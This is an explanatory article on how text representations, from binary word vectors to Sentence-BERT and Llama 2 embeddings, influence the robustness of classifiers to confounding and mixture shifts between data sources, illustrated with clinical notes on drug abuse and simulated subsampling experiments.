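# How text representations affect the robustness of classifiers to changes in their data sources

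## Text classifiers, their features and the shifts they meet

Text classification means sorting documents into categories by computer. Hospitals use it to find clinical notes that mention drug use, and online platforms use it to find hate speech. In supervised classification, people label example documents by hand, and a learning algorithm uses these examples to fit a rule that predicts the labels of new documents. The algorithm works on numbers, so each document must first be turned into a list of numbers, called its representation. The oldest representations record which words occur in the text, while newer ones come from neural networks trained on very large collections of text.

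Hand-labelled documents are scarce, particularly in medicine, so developers often pool documents from several places. The Social History Annotation Corpus, for example, combines American clinical notes from two sources. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) counted 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington Medical Center, of which 41.1% document drug abuse. The other 1,877 notes concern intensive care patients in the public database MIMIC-III, and 19.8% of them document drug abuse. If staff at the two places write differently, a classifier trained on the pooled notes can learn to treat one hospital's phrasing as evidence of drug abuse, and its predictions become less accurate when the two rates change. The text representation partly determines how much accuracy is lost and how well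 the known remedies work.

### Logistic regression

Most of the controlled studies of this problem keep the classifier simple and vary what goes into it. The simple classifier is logistic regression. It gives each coordinate x_j of the representation a weight β_j, adds up the weighted coordinates together with an intercept β_0, and treats the total as log-odds:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_k x_k

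Here p is the predicted probability that the label is positive. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a p of 0.5, 2.2 to about 0.9, and −2.2 to about 0.1.

For the sentence "Patient denies alcohol but uses heroin", let x_j be 1 if word j occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fitted intercept is −1.0 and the weights are 2.5 for "heroin", 0.5 for "uses", −1.2 for "denies" and 0 for the other words. The log-odds are then 0.8, and the predicted probability of drug abuse is 0.69. Ding and colleagues counted a note as positive if it documented current or past drug abuse and as negative otherwise, with alcohol in a separate category, so a positive prediction is correct for this sentence.

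Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights that make the labels in the training set as probable as possible. When there are more coordinates than documents, many sets of weights can fit the training labels perfectly, some of them with enormous values. The L2 penalty keeps the values down by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a constant λ, to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

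loss = −Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i) + λ Σ_j β_j²

Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smaller when a weight is spread over several coordinates than when it is concentrated on one. If two words always occur together, a weight of 2 on one of them adds 4 to the penalty, while a weight of 1 on each adds 2 and gives the same prediction. Training therefore assigns some of the weight to words that merely occur alongside the informative one. The penalty also depends on the scale of a coordinate. A coordinate that takes the value 10 where others take the value 1 needs a tenth of the weight for the same effect, which adds a hundredth of the penalty.

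### From a sentence to a list of numbers

The zeros and ones in the example form a binary unigram vector, which has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of just "alcohol", "but", "cocaine", "denies", "heroin", "patient" and "uses", the sentence becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). A real vocabulary has thousands of words. The vector does not encode word order, so "Patient uses alcohol but denies heroin" has the same vector and also gets a probability of 0.69, although it records no drug abuse.

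A representation with one coordinate per word loses word order, synonymy and context. A weight on "heroin" has no effect on a note that says "smack" instead, because the two words have separate, unconnected coordinates. "Uses" has the same coordinate whether the patient uses heroin or a walking frame. But anyone can read the fitted classifier, because each weight belongs to a word, so a person can notice a large weight on a hospital's standard heading.

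TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, keeps the same coordinates and changes the numbers in them. In its basic form the value for a word w is

(count of w in the document) × log( N / n_w )

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n_w the number that contain w. Suppose that "patient" occurs in 900 of 1,000 notes and "heroin" in 50. With natural logarithms the example sentence then has 0.11 in the coordinate for "patient" and 3.00 in the one for "heroin". The representation now carries how often a word occurs and how unusual it is, which the zeros and ones left out. It is still blind to order and synonyms. Rarity is also no guarantee of relevance, since an uncommon abbreviation peculiar to one hospital gets a high value on the same terms as the name of a drug.

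Averaged word vectors deal with synonyms. A method such as GloVe assigns every word a dense vector, typically of 50 to 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "heroin" and "cocaine", therefore get similar vectors. The average of its words' vectors represents the sentence, but the individual coordinates have no meaning that a person could name. The average also ignores word order, so the two example sentences again get the same vector. On some tasks, averaged dense vectors do worse than TF-IDF. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared methods on pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Similarity by TF-IDF had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements, compared with 0.34 for similarity by averaged GloVe vectors.

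BERT, a pretrained transformer neural network, adds word order and context. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a vector for each token from all the others and their positions. The vector for "uses" in "uses heroin" therefore differs from the one in "uses a walking frame", and the two example sentences no longer have the same representation. Averaging the token vectors into one sentence embedding works badly for judging similarity. Across seven benchmarks of sentence similarity, Reimers and Gurevych measured an average rank correlation of 0.55 for averaged BERT vectors and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors. The vector for BERT's special summary token, which many users took as a sentence embedding, reached 0.29.

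Sentence-BERT addresses this by training the network further so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. It trains on about a million sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Both sentences go through the same network, an arrangement called "siamese", and each sentence's token vectors are averaged to give the embeddings u and v. A small classifier predicts the relation between the sentences from u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v|, and its errors are used to update the network's weights. After one pass through the data, the average correlation on the seven benchmarks rose to 0.75.

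The model behind most of the Sentence-BERT results on changing sources is a later and smaller relative, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It has six transformer layers and gives every text 384 numbers. Hugging Face's *Train a Sentence Embedding Model with 1 Billion Training Pairs* describes how the company's volunteers trained models of this family. Each training pair consists of two texts a_i and p_i that belong together, such as a question and its answer or the title of a paper and the title of a paper it cites. The network has to pick out the right partner for each text among all the partners in the batch, and the loss is the cross-entropy of that choice:

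−(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(C · sim(a_i, p_i)) / Σ_j exp(C · sim(a_i, p_j)) ]

Here n is the number of pairs in the batch, sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and C is a scaling factor, typically 20. The loss falls as embeddings from the same pair become more similar and embeddings from different pairs become less similar.

In a demonstration by Sentence Transformers, the software library that distributes the model, "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a similarity of 0.67, although they share no words. Each has a similarity below 0.15 to "He drove to the stadium". In the clinical notes, "smack" should likewise have an embedding close to that of "heroin". The embedding may still keep traits of the hospital, however. The batches in the Hugging Face project mixed at least two datasets, and an embedding that reflects the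 dataset can help to distinguish a text's match from unrelated texts that come from another dataset.

General language models can also turn texts into vectors. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, ran each text through Llama 2, a text-generating model from Meta, without asking for any output text. They averaged the last-layer vectors of all the tokens, which had worked better in preliminary tests than using only the last token's vector. The three sizes of the model give 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 numbers per text. Models of this type calculate each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the vector reflects word order and earlier context but not later words. Llama 2 is trained to predict the next token and, unlike Sentence-BERT, has no training step that brings the vectors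 of sentences with similar meanings closer together.

In these studies, both kinds of embedding are frozen, meaning that the pretrained network stays unchanged and only the logistic regression on top is fitted to the labels. Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's own weights on the labelled documents. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (2024), fine-tunes Llama 2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised pretraining procedure. A fine-tuned encoder can learn to place "denies heroin" and "uses heroin" far apart because their labels differ. It can also learn to separate notes from two hospitals if that helps predict the training labels. Its representation therefore depends on the mix of notes in the training set.

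| Representation | Numbers per text | Same vector for both example sentences? | Related words close together? | Can a person read a coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigram vector | one per vocabulary word | yes | no | yes |
| TF-IDF | one per vocabulary word | yes | no | yes |
| Averaged word vectors | typically 50 to 300 | yes | yes | no |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | no | yes | no |
| Averaged Llama 2 token vectors | 4,096 to 8,192 | no | yes | no |
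| Fine-tuned encoder (RoBERTa, base size) | 768 | no | yes, subject to the labels | no |

"No" in the third column means only that the two vectors differ. A logistic regression can't use the difference unless it lies along a direction that also separates other positive notes from other negative ones.

Differences in representation length also complicate comparisons. Ding and colleagues trained on 800 clinical notes at a time in their Llama 2 study, and even the smallest version of the model represented each note with five times as many coordinates as there were notes. The L2 penalty affects the fitted classifier much more in that case than with 384 coordinates. They acknowledge that classifiers of such different sizes are arguably not strictly comparable.

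The encoders in these experiments are old and small by 2026 standards. Sentence Transformers' current guide, *Pretrained Models*, opens with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which has roughly 0.6 billion parameters and returns 1,024 numbers per text. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 22 million parameters. Among the library's original models, the guide lists it as the fast option and ranks a larger model, all-mpnet-base-v2, first for quality. The guide also warns that a model that ranks high on the public embedding leaderboard may not do as well on a user's own task. A newer encoder may well represent meaning better, but similarity benchmarks do not measure whether it is also less sensitive to the source of a text.

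### Sources, confounders and kinds of shift

X stands for the representation of a text, Y for its label and Z for its source, such as the hospital, forum or newspaper it comes from. Clinical researchers call the source "provenance". In statistics, a confounder is a variable that is related to both of the things under study and accounts for some or all of the link between them. Age is the usual example in medicine, since it raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, applied the idea to text. Z is a confounder for a classifier when it influences both the wording, through P(X|Z), and the label, through P(Y|Z). The two hospitals in the drug abuse corpus have different positive rates, so the source is a confounder there if their notes also differ in style.

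A confounder harms predictions mainly when the distribution of the data differs between training and use. Researchers call this difference a shift and distinguish several kinds by what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label holds:

P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), with P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X)

Ding gives the example of a smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

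Prior shift, or target shift, runs the other way. The labels become more or less common, and the inputs that go with each label stay the same:

P_train(Y) ≠ P_test(Y), with P_train(X|Y) = P_test(X|Y)

Influenza is more common in winter, but it causes the same fever and cough in any season. A model trained on winter data will overestimate the probability of influenza in summer.

The other two kinds involve the source. Mixture shift is a change in the share of documents from each source, with each source unchanged in itself:

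P_train(Z) ≠ P_test(Z), with P_train(X,Y|Z) = P_test(X,Y|Z)

Confounding shift is a change in how common the label is within a source:

P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z)

Ding's thesis calls the latter "provenance shift" when the confounder is the source. The thesis assumes that the distribution of texts within each source stays the same. Strictly, this can hold only among texts with the same label, that is, for P(X|Y,Z), because a hospital where more patients abuse drugs will also have more notes that name drugs.

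An invented case in the thesis has both shifts at once.

| | Training notes | Positive in training | Test notes | Positive in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | 10% | 120 | 50% |
| Hospital B | 600 | 50% | 80 | 10% |

Hospital A's share of the notes rises from 25% to 60%, which is the mixture shift, and the hospitals swap positive rates, which is the confounding shift. If only the shares had changed, the overall positive rate would have dropped from 40% to 26%, so a mixture shift can look like a prior shift to anyone who counts labels without looking at sources. Unlike a prior shift, however, a mixture shift also changes what the positive notes are like. Hospital A would supply 23% of them instead of 6%, and they would read more like Hospital A's notes.

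A classifier that recognises the hospital from the text can still perform well under a pure mixture shift. It has learned to associate Hospital A's style with few positives and Hospital B's with many, and these associations still hold because each hospital's positive rate is unchanged. If the two rates swap, the associations are wrong for both hospitals. The more clearly the representation reveals the source, the more heavily the classifier can rely on them.

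Landeiro and Culotta illustrate confounding shift with a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Gender is the confounder, like the hospital in the example above. In the training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke. Words that women use more often than men therefore get positive weights, although they have nothing to do with tobacco. These weights help if the new users show the same pattern. But if only 10% of the new women smoke, while the rate for men stays at 50%, the classifier mistakes non-smoking women for smokers.

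To see how large the error can be, suppose there are as many women as men and the tweets reveal only gender. The best rule on the training data is to predict "smoker" for every woman and guess for the men. It is right for 90% of the women and half of the men, or 70% overall. On the new users, the same rule is right for 10% of the women and half of the men, or 30% overall. In the logistic regression, being a woman adds 2.2 to the log-odds of smoking at training time but should subtract 2.2 for the new users. Words about cigarettes can make up for some of that gap, but they have to outweigh it in every tweet history with strong gender cues.

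Such reversals are extreme, but milder shifts have ordinary causes. Landeiro and Culotta name two. Labelling is expensive and training sets are small, so a link between confounder and label may be due to chance. Links also change over time. On social media, for example, an interest in some topic can indicate one political affiliation this year and the opposite one the next. The drug abuse corpus adds a third cause, which is how the data were selected. Ding and colleagues think that the gap between 41.1% and 19.8% likely reflects how the corpus builders chose notes at the two sites, rather than how common drug abuse is there. If a classifier were used on all the notes of both hospitals, the rates could immediately be quite different from those in the corpus.

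### Precision, recall and AUPRC

Measuring the effect of a shift requires a score. A classifier ranks documents by their predicted probability of being positive and flags those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are actually positive. Recall is the share of positive documents that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve, AUPRC, summarizes the whole ranking in one number, with a maximum of 1.

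For example, suppose a classifier ranks five notes from highest to lowest predicted probability, and their true labels in that order are positive, negative, positive, negative and negative. A threshold just below the first note gives a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. Lowering it to just below the third note captures the second positive, which raises recall to 1 and reduces precision to two thirds. The average of the precision at the two positive notes, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.83.

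Replacing each negative note with two changes only the positive rate, which falls from 40% to 25%. The classifier separates positives from negatives exactly as well as before, but the second positive note now comes fourth, so the precision there is one half and the estimate drops to 0.75. The other common score for an ordering, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive document ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.83 in both cases. Ding nevertheless preferred AUPRC because it discriminates better between classifiers when positives are rare.

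The AUPRC expected by chance also depends on the positive rate. If documents are ranked at random, the flagged documents contain about the same share of positives as the whole set at every threshold, so AUPRC is about equal to the positive rate. In the Llama 2 study, Ding and colleagues tested clinical notes at overall positive rates of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.72. An AUPRC of 0.75 would be a strong result at a rate of 0.20 but hardly better than chance at 0.72.

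A drop in AUPRC between two test sets is therefore evidence of damage from a confounding shift only if both sets have the same overall positive rate. Both 2023 studies keep that rate equal in training and test data and vary only how the positives are split between the sources. Ding's thesis also describes a version of the test without this constraint, which allows more extreme shifts when one source has few positive documents. In that version, some of the change in AUPRC can come simply from the change in the positive rate.

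## How a classifier comes to rely on the source of a text

A text classifier can learn to rely on the source even if its training data don't record where each text came from. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias in regression. If an analyst leaves a relevant variable out of a model, the estimated effects of the remaining variables include part of its effect.

### Omitted-variable bias

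Landeiro and Culotta start from a linear model in which an outcome y depends on a feature x and a confounder z:

y = β_0 + β_1 x + β_2 z + ε

β_1 is the effect of x when z is fixed, β_2 is the effect of z when x is fixed, and ε is random error. They also assume a linear relation between the confounder and the feature, with its own error term τ:

z = δ_0 + δ_1 x + τ

If the analyst leaves out z, its effect has to pass through x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

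y = (β_0 + β_2 δ_0) + (β_1 + β_2 δ_1) x + (ε + β_2 τ)

The weight on x is now β_1 + β_2 δ_1 instead of β_1, so the bias is β_2 δ_1, the product of the confounder's link to the outcome and its link to the feature. The bias disappears if either link is zero.

For a text classifier, y is the label, z is the source and x might be the presence of a particular section heading. Suppose two sources supply equal numbers of texts, and the positive rate is 0.5 in source 0 and 0.1 in source 1. The heading occurs in 20% of the texts from source 0 and 80% of those from source 1, whatever their label. Within each source, the heading does not help predict the label, so β_1 is 0. The positive rate is 0.4 lower in source 1 than in source 0, so β_2 is −0.4. Source 1 supplies 80% of the texts with the heading and 20% of those without it, so δ_1 is 0.6. The fitted weight is therefore −0.24. Counting texts gives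 the same difference, since 18% of the texts with the heading are positive, compared with 42% of those without it. If the two positive rates later swap, β_2 becomes +0.4 and the heading should have a weight of +0.24.

With many features, δ_1 becomes the weights of a linear model that predicts the source from the text, with one weight for each coordinate of the representation. The label classifier therefore contains a copy of this source classifier, scaled by β_2. This is also true with embeddings, but no single coordinate of an embedding stands for a heading. The copy is spread across many coordinates, so a person reading the weights would not notice it.

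The formula is exact only for linear regression. In logistic regression, leaving out z changes the other weights somewhat even if z is unrelated to the other features, and the L2 penalty also changes them. Landeiro and Culotta use the derivation to motivate their method and don't claim that it gives the exact bias of a text classifier.

Their fitted classifiers do show the effect, however. One of them predicts from people's tweets whether they live in New York or Los Angeles, and in one training set 90% of the New Yorkers were men. Words such as "bestie", "makeup" and "leggings" were among the best clues to gender. The classifier gave them smaller weights than place words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers", but not zero. Some of the roughly 22,000 features even had the wrong sign. Such a word points to one city within each gender but to the other city in the pooled data, a reversal known as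 Simpson's paradox. The share of these words grew quickly as the link between gender and city approached its extremes. Landeiro and Culotta's *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), an earlier account of these experiments, reports that accuracy on one dataset fell from 85% to 60% as the training and test sets diverged.

### The two links in real data

In medicine, we have good reason to expect a link between source and text. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a 2020 systematic review, reports that the structure and style of clinical narratives can vary greatly between institutions. Ding gives dialects and note headers as examples of such differences. In most of the studies reviewed, researchers used only notes from their own institutions, so they had little chance to notice the problem.

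As in the drug abuse corpus, the link between source and label often comes from the way researchers collected the data. Ding's thesis combines two hate speech datasets. Annotators wrote the texts in the first to resemble real posts, and 46% of its 41,144 entries are hate speech. The second contains 10,703 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 11% of them are labeled hate speech. In the combined data, a text in the forum's style is therefore less likely to be labeled hate speech than one in the style of the first dataset.

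When the share of each class varies between sources, a classifier can predict the class partly from the source alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* reports a test of this for brain scans. The share of patients varied between scanning sites, and the Oregon site, for example, had 6 patients and 28 controls. A linear model that received only the name of the site predicted ADHD with an accuracy of 66.0% and autism with 55.0%. Models that received the scans reached 67.4% and 64.3%. The paper describes both of these as much higher, but for ADHD the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. A model could therefore reach almost the same accuracy on ADHD by recognising only the site, although the comparison doesn't prove that the scan models did so.

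Sometimes the confounder and the label coincide completely. Landeiro and Culotta also predict the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. In the 36th Parliament, every Liberal in the data belonged to the governing party and every Conservative to the opposition. Phrases typical of government speakers therefore predicted that a speaker was Liberal as well as phrases about Liberal policy did, and no analysis of that Parliament alone could distinguish the two kinds of phrase. By the 39th Parliament the Conservatives were in government, so a classifier that had learned to associate government phrases with Liberals would tend to assign them to the wrong party.

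### The same evidence from two sources

The damage from a confounding shift depends on how much the source contributes to a prediction compared with everything else in the text. As an illustration, take again two equal sources with positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1. One of the training sets in Ding's thesis has exactly these proportions, with 400 texts from each source, of which 200 and 40 are positive. For a classifier that recognises the source perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text is positive:

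odds = E × r / (1 − r)

Here r is the positive rate in the text's source. The task evidence, E, is how many times more likely the text's wording is in a positive text than in a negative one from the same source. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

Suppose the task evidence is 4 to 1. If the text comes from source 0, the odds are 4 × 1 and the probability is 0.80. If it comes from source 1, the odds are 4 × 1/9 and the probability is 0.31. Both values are correct as long as the positive rates stay the same. If the rates swap, the correct values are 0.31 for source 0 and 0.80 for source 1, but the classifier still returns 0.80 and 0.31. Each prediction is off by 0.49, and the classifier puts both texts on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold.

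When the task evidence is 100 to 1, the classifier returns 0.99 for source 0 and 0.92 for source 1. After the swap the correct values are 0.92 and 0.99, so each prediction is off by only 0.07 and both texts stay on the right side of the threshold. On the log-odds scale the error is 2.2 in both cases. Evidence of 4 to 1 adds 1.4 to the log-odds, less than the error, while evidence of 100 to 1 adds 4.6.

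The swap also disturbs the order in which the classifier ranks the texts, which determines scores such as AUPRC. Of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative text in the training data, 54% combine a positive text from source 0 with a negative text from source 1, and recognising the source helps the classifier rank these pairs correctly. In another 6%, the sources are reversed, and recognising the source makes the ranking worse. The swap exchanges these two percentages, so in more than half of the pairs, the classifier ranks the positive text higher only if its task evidence is more than nine times that of the negative text. In the remaining 40%, both texts come from the same source, and the swap does not affect how the classifier orders them.

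### When recognising the source helps

Now suppose the positive rates stay at 0.5 and 0.1 but source 0's share of the texts falls from 50% to 10%, which is a pure mixture shift. For task evidence of 4 to 1, a classifier that recognises the source still returns 0.80 and 0.31, and both values remain correct.

A classifier that can't recognise the source does worse under this shift. It can only use the average positive rate in the training data, 0.3, so it gives every text whose evidence favours positive by 4 to 1 a 0.63 probability of being positive. In the new mixture the average rate is 0.14, and only 39% of these texts are positive.

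Most representations fall between these two cases, because they reveal the source of some texts clearly and leave others in doubt. Let q be the probability, judging by style alone, that a text comes from source 0. If style is unrelated to the label within each source, the best classifier replaces r with a weighted average of the two rates:

r = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.1

For a text with q = 0.9 and task evidence of 4 to 1, the prediction is 0.77. However, q depends partly on how common each source is. When source 0 supplies only 10% of the texts, the same style implies a q of 0.5, and the correct prediction is 0.63. Under a mixture shift, a classifier with partial information about the source therefore makes errors that a classifier with complete information avoids.

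Ding's results for fine-tuned networks fit this account. When the ratio of the sources' positive rates was the same in testing as in training, ordinary fine-tuned models had a higher AUPRC than versions from which Ding had subtracted what a network learns when trained to recognise the source. Ding had expected this, since associations with the source still hold in that situation. Removing source cues therefore lowers performance if the positive rates turn out to be stable, and developers rarely know in advance whether they will be.

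### Two opposed effects of a richer representation

A representation that captures word order, context and synonyms can reveal the source more clearly, which moves q in the example closer to 0 or 1 and increases the harm from a swap. It can also carry more task evidence, which increases E for positive texts and reduces that harm.

The table gives the predicted probabilities for both levels of task evidence, with the correct values after the swap in the last row.

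| How clearly the style reveals the source | Source 0, evidence 4 to 1 | Source 1, evidence 4 to 1 | Source 0, evidence 100 to 1 | Source 1, evidence 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| With 90% probability | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| With certainty | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Correct value after the swap | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Suppose a word-presence vector reveals the source with 90% probability and provides task evidence of 4 to 1. After the swap, a classifier's predictions from it are off by about 0.44 on average. An embedding that makes the source certain but leaves the task evidence at 4 to 1 increases the average error to 0.49. If the embedding also raises the task evidence to 100 to 1, the error drops to 0.07. An embedding can therefore identify the hospital better than the word-presence vector and still be safer to use.

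Which effect is larger depends on the task. In the clinical notes, synonyms and negation matter, so an embedding can capture task evidence that a word-presence vector misses. If a few words almost always determine the label, a word-presence vector already contains most of the task evidence, and a richer representation may add mainly source cues. The example also assumes that a given wording is equally strong evidence in both sources. If the hospitals use the same phrase differently, that assumption fails, and a classifier might need to use the source to interpret the phrase correctly.

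Landeiro and Culotta's experiments with Yelp reviews are relevant to both effects. They classified reviews as positive or negative, and one of the confounders was the reviewer's gender. Without any shift, logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.95 on this task (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). A classifier trained to predict gender from the same kind of text reached only 0.64. Changing the link between gender and sentiment reduced the sentiment classifier's performance very little. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this both to sentiment being easy to predict from a review and to gender being hard to predict.

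Another confounder in the same data, the type of business (food or non-food), helps to separate the two explanations. Business type should be obvious from the vocabulary of most reviews, and the task was still sentiment, so the task evidence was about as strong as before. This time the shift hurt performance substantially, since adjusting for the confounders raised F1 by up to 20% compared with ordinary logistic regression. Strong task evidence was evidently not enough to protect the classifier from a confounder that was easy to detect from the text. The weak link between gender and wording therefore better explains the small effect of gender.

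### How well text reveals its source

Researchers can measure the link between text and source by training a classifier to predict the source. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) did this for large text collections used to train language models. They fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter transformer on texts from each collection and tested it on an equal number of new texts from each.

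Some sources are easy to tell apart because they contain very different kinds of text, such as code and encyclopedia articles. The RedPajama collection has six sources: scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia articles, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and two sets of web pages. The classifier identified the correct source for 98.25% of the texts.

The more informative tests used datasets that look alike. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all contain ordinary web pages from the same public archive, Common Crawl, and their creators removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. The classifier still chose the right dataset 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five web datasets it was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached about 87%. Two machine learning researchers who studied examples from these two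 datasets and then sorted 100 new texts averaged 63%. Two people are a small sample, but the gap suggests that a classifier may find differences between notes from two hospitals even when a reader sees no difference in style.

Mansour and Heckel then looked for the cues that reveal a text's source. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting from C4 and FineWeb lowered the accuracy from 87.4% to 72.4%. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the texts, and trained classifiers on the results. The accuracy was 83.2% when the model rewrote the texts sentence by sentence and kept the format, 79.5% when it could rephrase more freely, and 66.0% when it also had to avoid unnecessary line breaks and lists. Changing the wording thus lowered the accuracy much less than changing the formatting did.

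Some of these cues come from software rather than from the writers. In another web dataset, DCLM-Baseline, the text-extraction software often inserted line breaks between sentences, which makes the dataset's texts easy to recognise. The software that exports a hospital's notes could add similar cues.

A classifier that used only word frequencies distinguished C4 from FineWeb 63.5% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the transformer on unformatted text. This gap suggests that word order and context help reveal the source. The difference in representation may not explain the whole gap, though, because only the transformer was pretrained.

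Representations differ in which cues they preserve. A binary unigram vector does not record line breaks. The tokenizer of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 discards line breaks and capital letters before the text reaches the network, while Llama 2's tokenizer keeps both. If two hospitals differ mainly in the layout of their notes, Llama 2 embeddings may therefore reveal the hospital much more clearly than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. If the hospitals differ in vocabulary, all three representations can reflect the difference.

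A classifier can predict a text's source by recognising its label, so high accuracy in predicting the source does not prove that the text contains source cues in the strict sense. In the example with positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1, assigning every positive text to source 0 and every negative text to source 1 is right 70% of the time. In the drug abuse corpus, the same rule would be right for 61% of the notes if both hospitals supplied equal numbers. A source classifier could reach that accuracy by recognising only drug abuse. A fair test compares texts with the same label, or uses a sample in which both sources have the same positive rate. A similar problem affects some of Mansour and Heckel's higher figures. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains mostly educational and scientific texts, so a classifier can often identify it by topic.

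Larger networks can find source information that smaller ones miss. Mansour and Heckel collected answers to the same set of prompts from two chatbots, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The 160-million-parameter transformer had an error rate of 48.7% in telling the two chatbots' answers apart, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned LLM2Vec, a text encoder built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for the same task, and the error rate fell to 30%. The texts had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the stronger encoder. This is direct evidence for the harmful effect of a stronger encoder, which is that it picks up more source information. The experiment had no second task to test for the opposing effect, that the encoder also picks up more task evidence.

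All these networks were trained to tell sources apart, unlike a frozen embedding. Logistic regression on a frozen embedding can use only the source information that lies along a single direction. The networks' accuracies therefore indicate how much source information the texts contain, but a frozen embedding may keep less of it.

Training a model to predict the next token encourages it to keep a good deal of information about a text's source, because the style of a document helps to predict how it continues. Mansour and Heckel found signs of this in generated text. They took a language model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data came from seven sources, prompted it with single random tokens, and classified 2,048 of the resulting texts by source. For most sources, the proportions roughly matched those in the training data. In another test, a classifier trained to distinguish three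 web datasets correctly identified the source of 89.2% of texts generated by models that were each trained on one of those datasets, compared with 89.8% of the original texts. To continue a document in the style of one source, a model almost certainly needs some information about that source in its internal vectors. Llama 2 embeddings are averages of such vectors, so they probably contain source information too, but these tests do not measure how much of it remains after averaging or how easily a logistic regression could use it.

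## How robustness to a change of sources is measured

To measure how a confounding shift affects a classifier, researchers need test sets in which nothing else changes. Real datasets from different years usually also differ in topics, authors and overall positive rate. Landeiro and Culotta therefore create the shift themselves by changing which documents go into the training and test sets, without altering any text or label. Ding and colleagues adapted the method to documents from two sources.

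### Simulating a shift by subsampling

The method divides the documents into four groups, the positive and negative documents from each of the two sources. Drawing documents at random within a group leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged, so only the proportions of the four groups differ between training and test data. The steps are:

1. Choose the training positive rates p_0 and p_1 of the two sources and source 1's share of the documents, c. Together they determine the overall positive rate, P = (1 − c) p_0 + c p_1.
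2. Use the same P and the same c for the test set.
3. Choose a test alpha, which is the positive rate in source 1 divided by the positive rate in source 0.
4. Solve for the two test rates: q_0 = P / (1 − c + c × alpha) and q_1 = alpha × q_0.
5. Draw the training and test documents from the four groups, using no document twice.
6. Fit the classifier and calculate its AUPRC on the test set.
7. Repeat with new random draws, and then with other values of the test alpha.

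For example, suppose the training and test sets each contain 1,000 documents, with 500 from each source and 300 positives in total. In training, 250 of the positives come from source 0 and 50 from source 1. The positive rate is 0.5 for source 0 and 0.1 for source 1, so the training alpha is 0.2. For a test alpha of 5, q_0 is 0.3 / (0.5 + 2.5) = 0.1 and q_1 is 0.5, so the test set needs 50 positives from source 0 and 250 from source 1.

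| Test alpha | Positives, source 0 | Positives, source 1 | Negatives, source 0 | Negatives, source 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as in training) | 250 | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 450 | 250 |

Every test set in the table has 300 positives and 700 negatives, which keeps the AUPRC values comparable.

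Creating an extreme shift requires discarding many documents. Landeiro and Culotta illustrate this with 100 Twitter users, 25 for each combination of gender and city. To make 90% of the men New Yorkers while keeping both genders and both cities equally common, they have to discard most of the men from Los Angeles and most of the women from New York, which leaves at most about 56 users.

The clinical notes have the same problem. In their first study, Ding and colleagues drew 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes, with training positive rates of 0.5 for the University of Washington and 0.2 for MIMIC-III. They tried 17 values for the share of MIMIC-III notes and 201 values for the test alpha, but only 1,287 of these 3,417 combinations were possible. For example, if MIMIC-III supplies 60% of the notes, the training set uses 240 of MIMIC-III's 371 positive notes. The remaining 131 allow a test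 alpha of at most about 3. In their Llama 2 study, they used only 800 training notes and 200 test notes so that more combinations would be possible.

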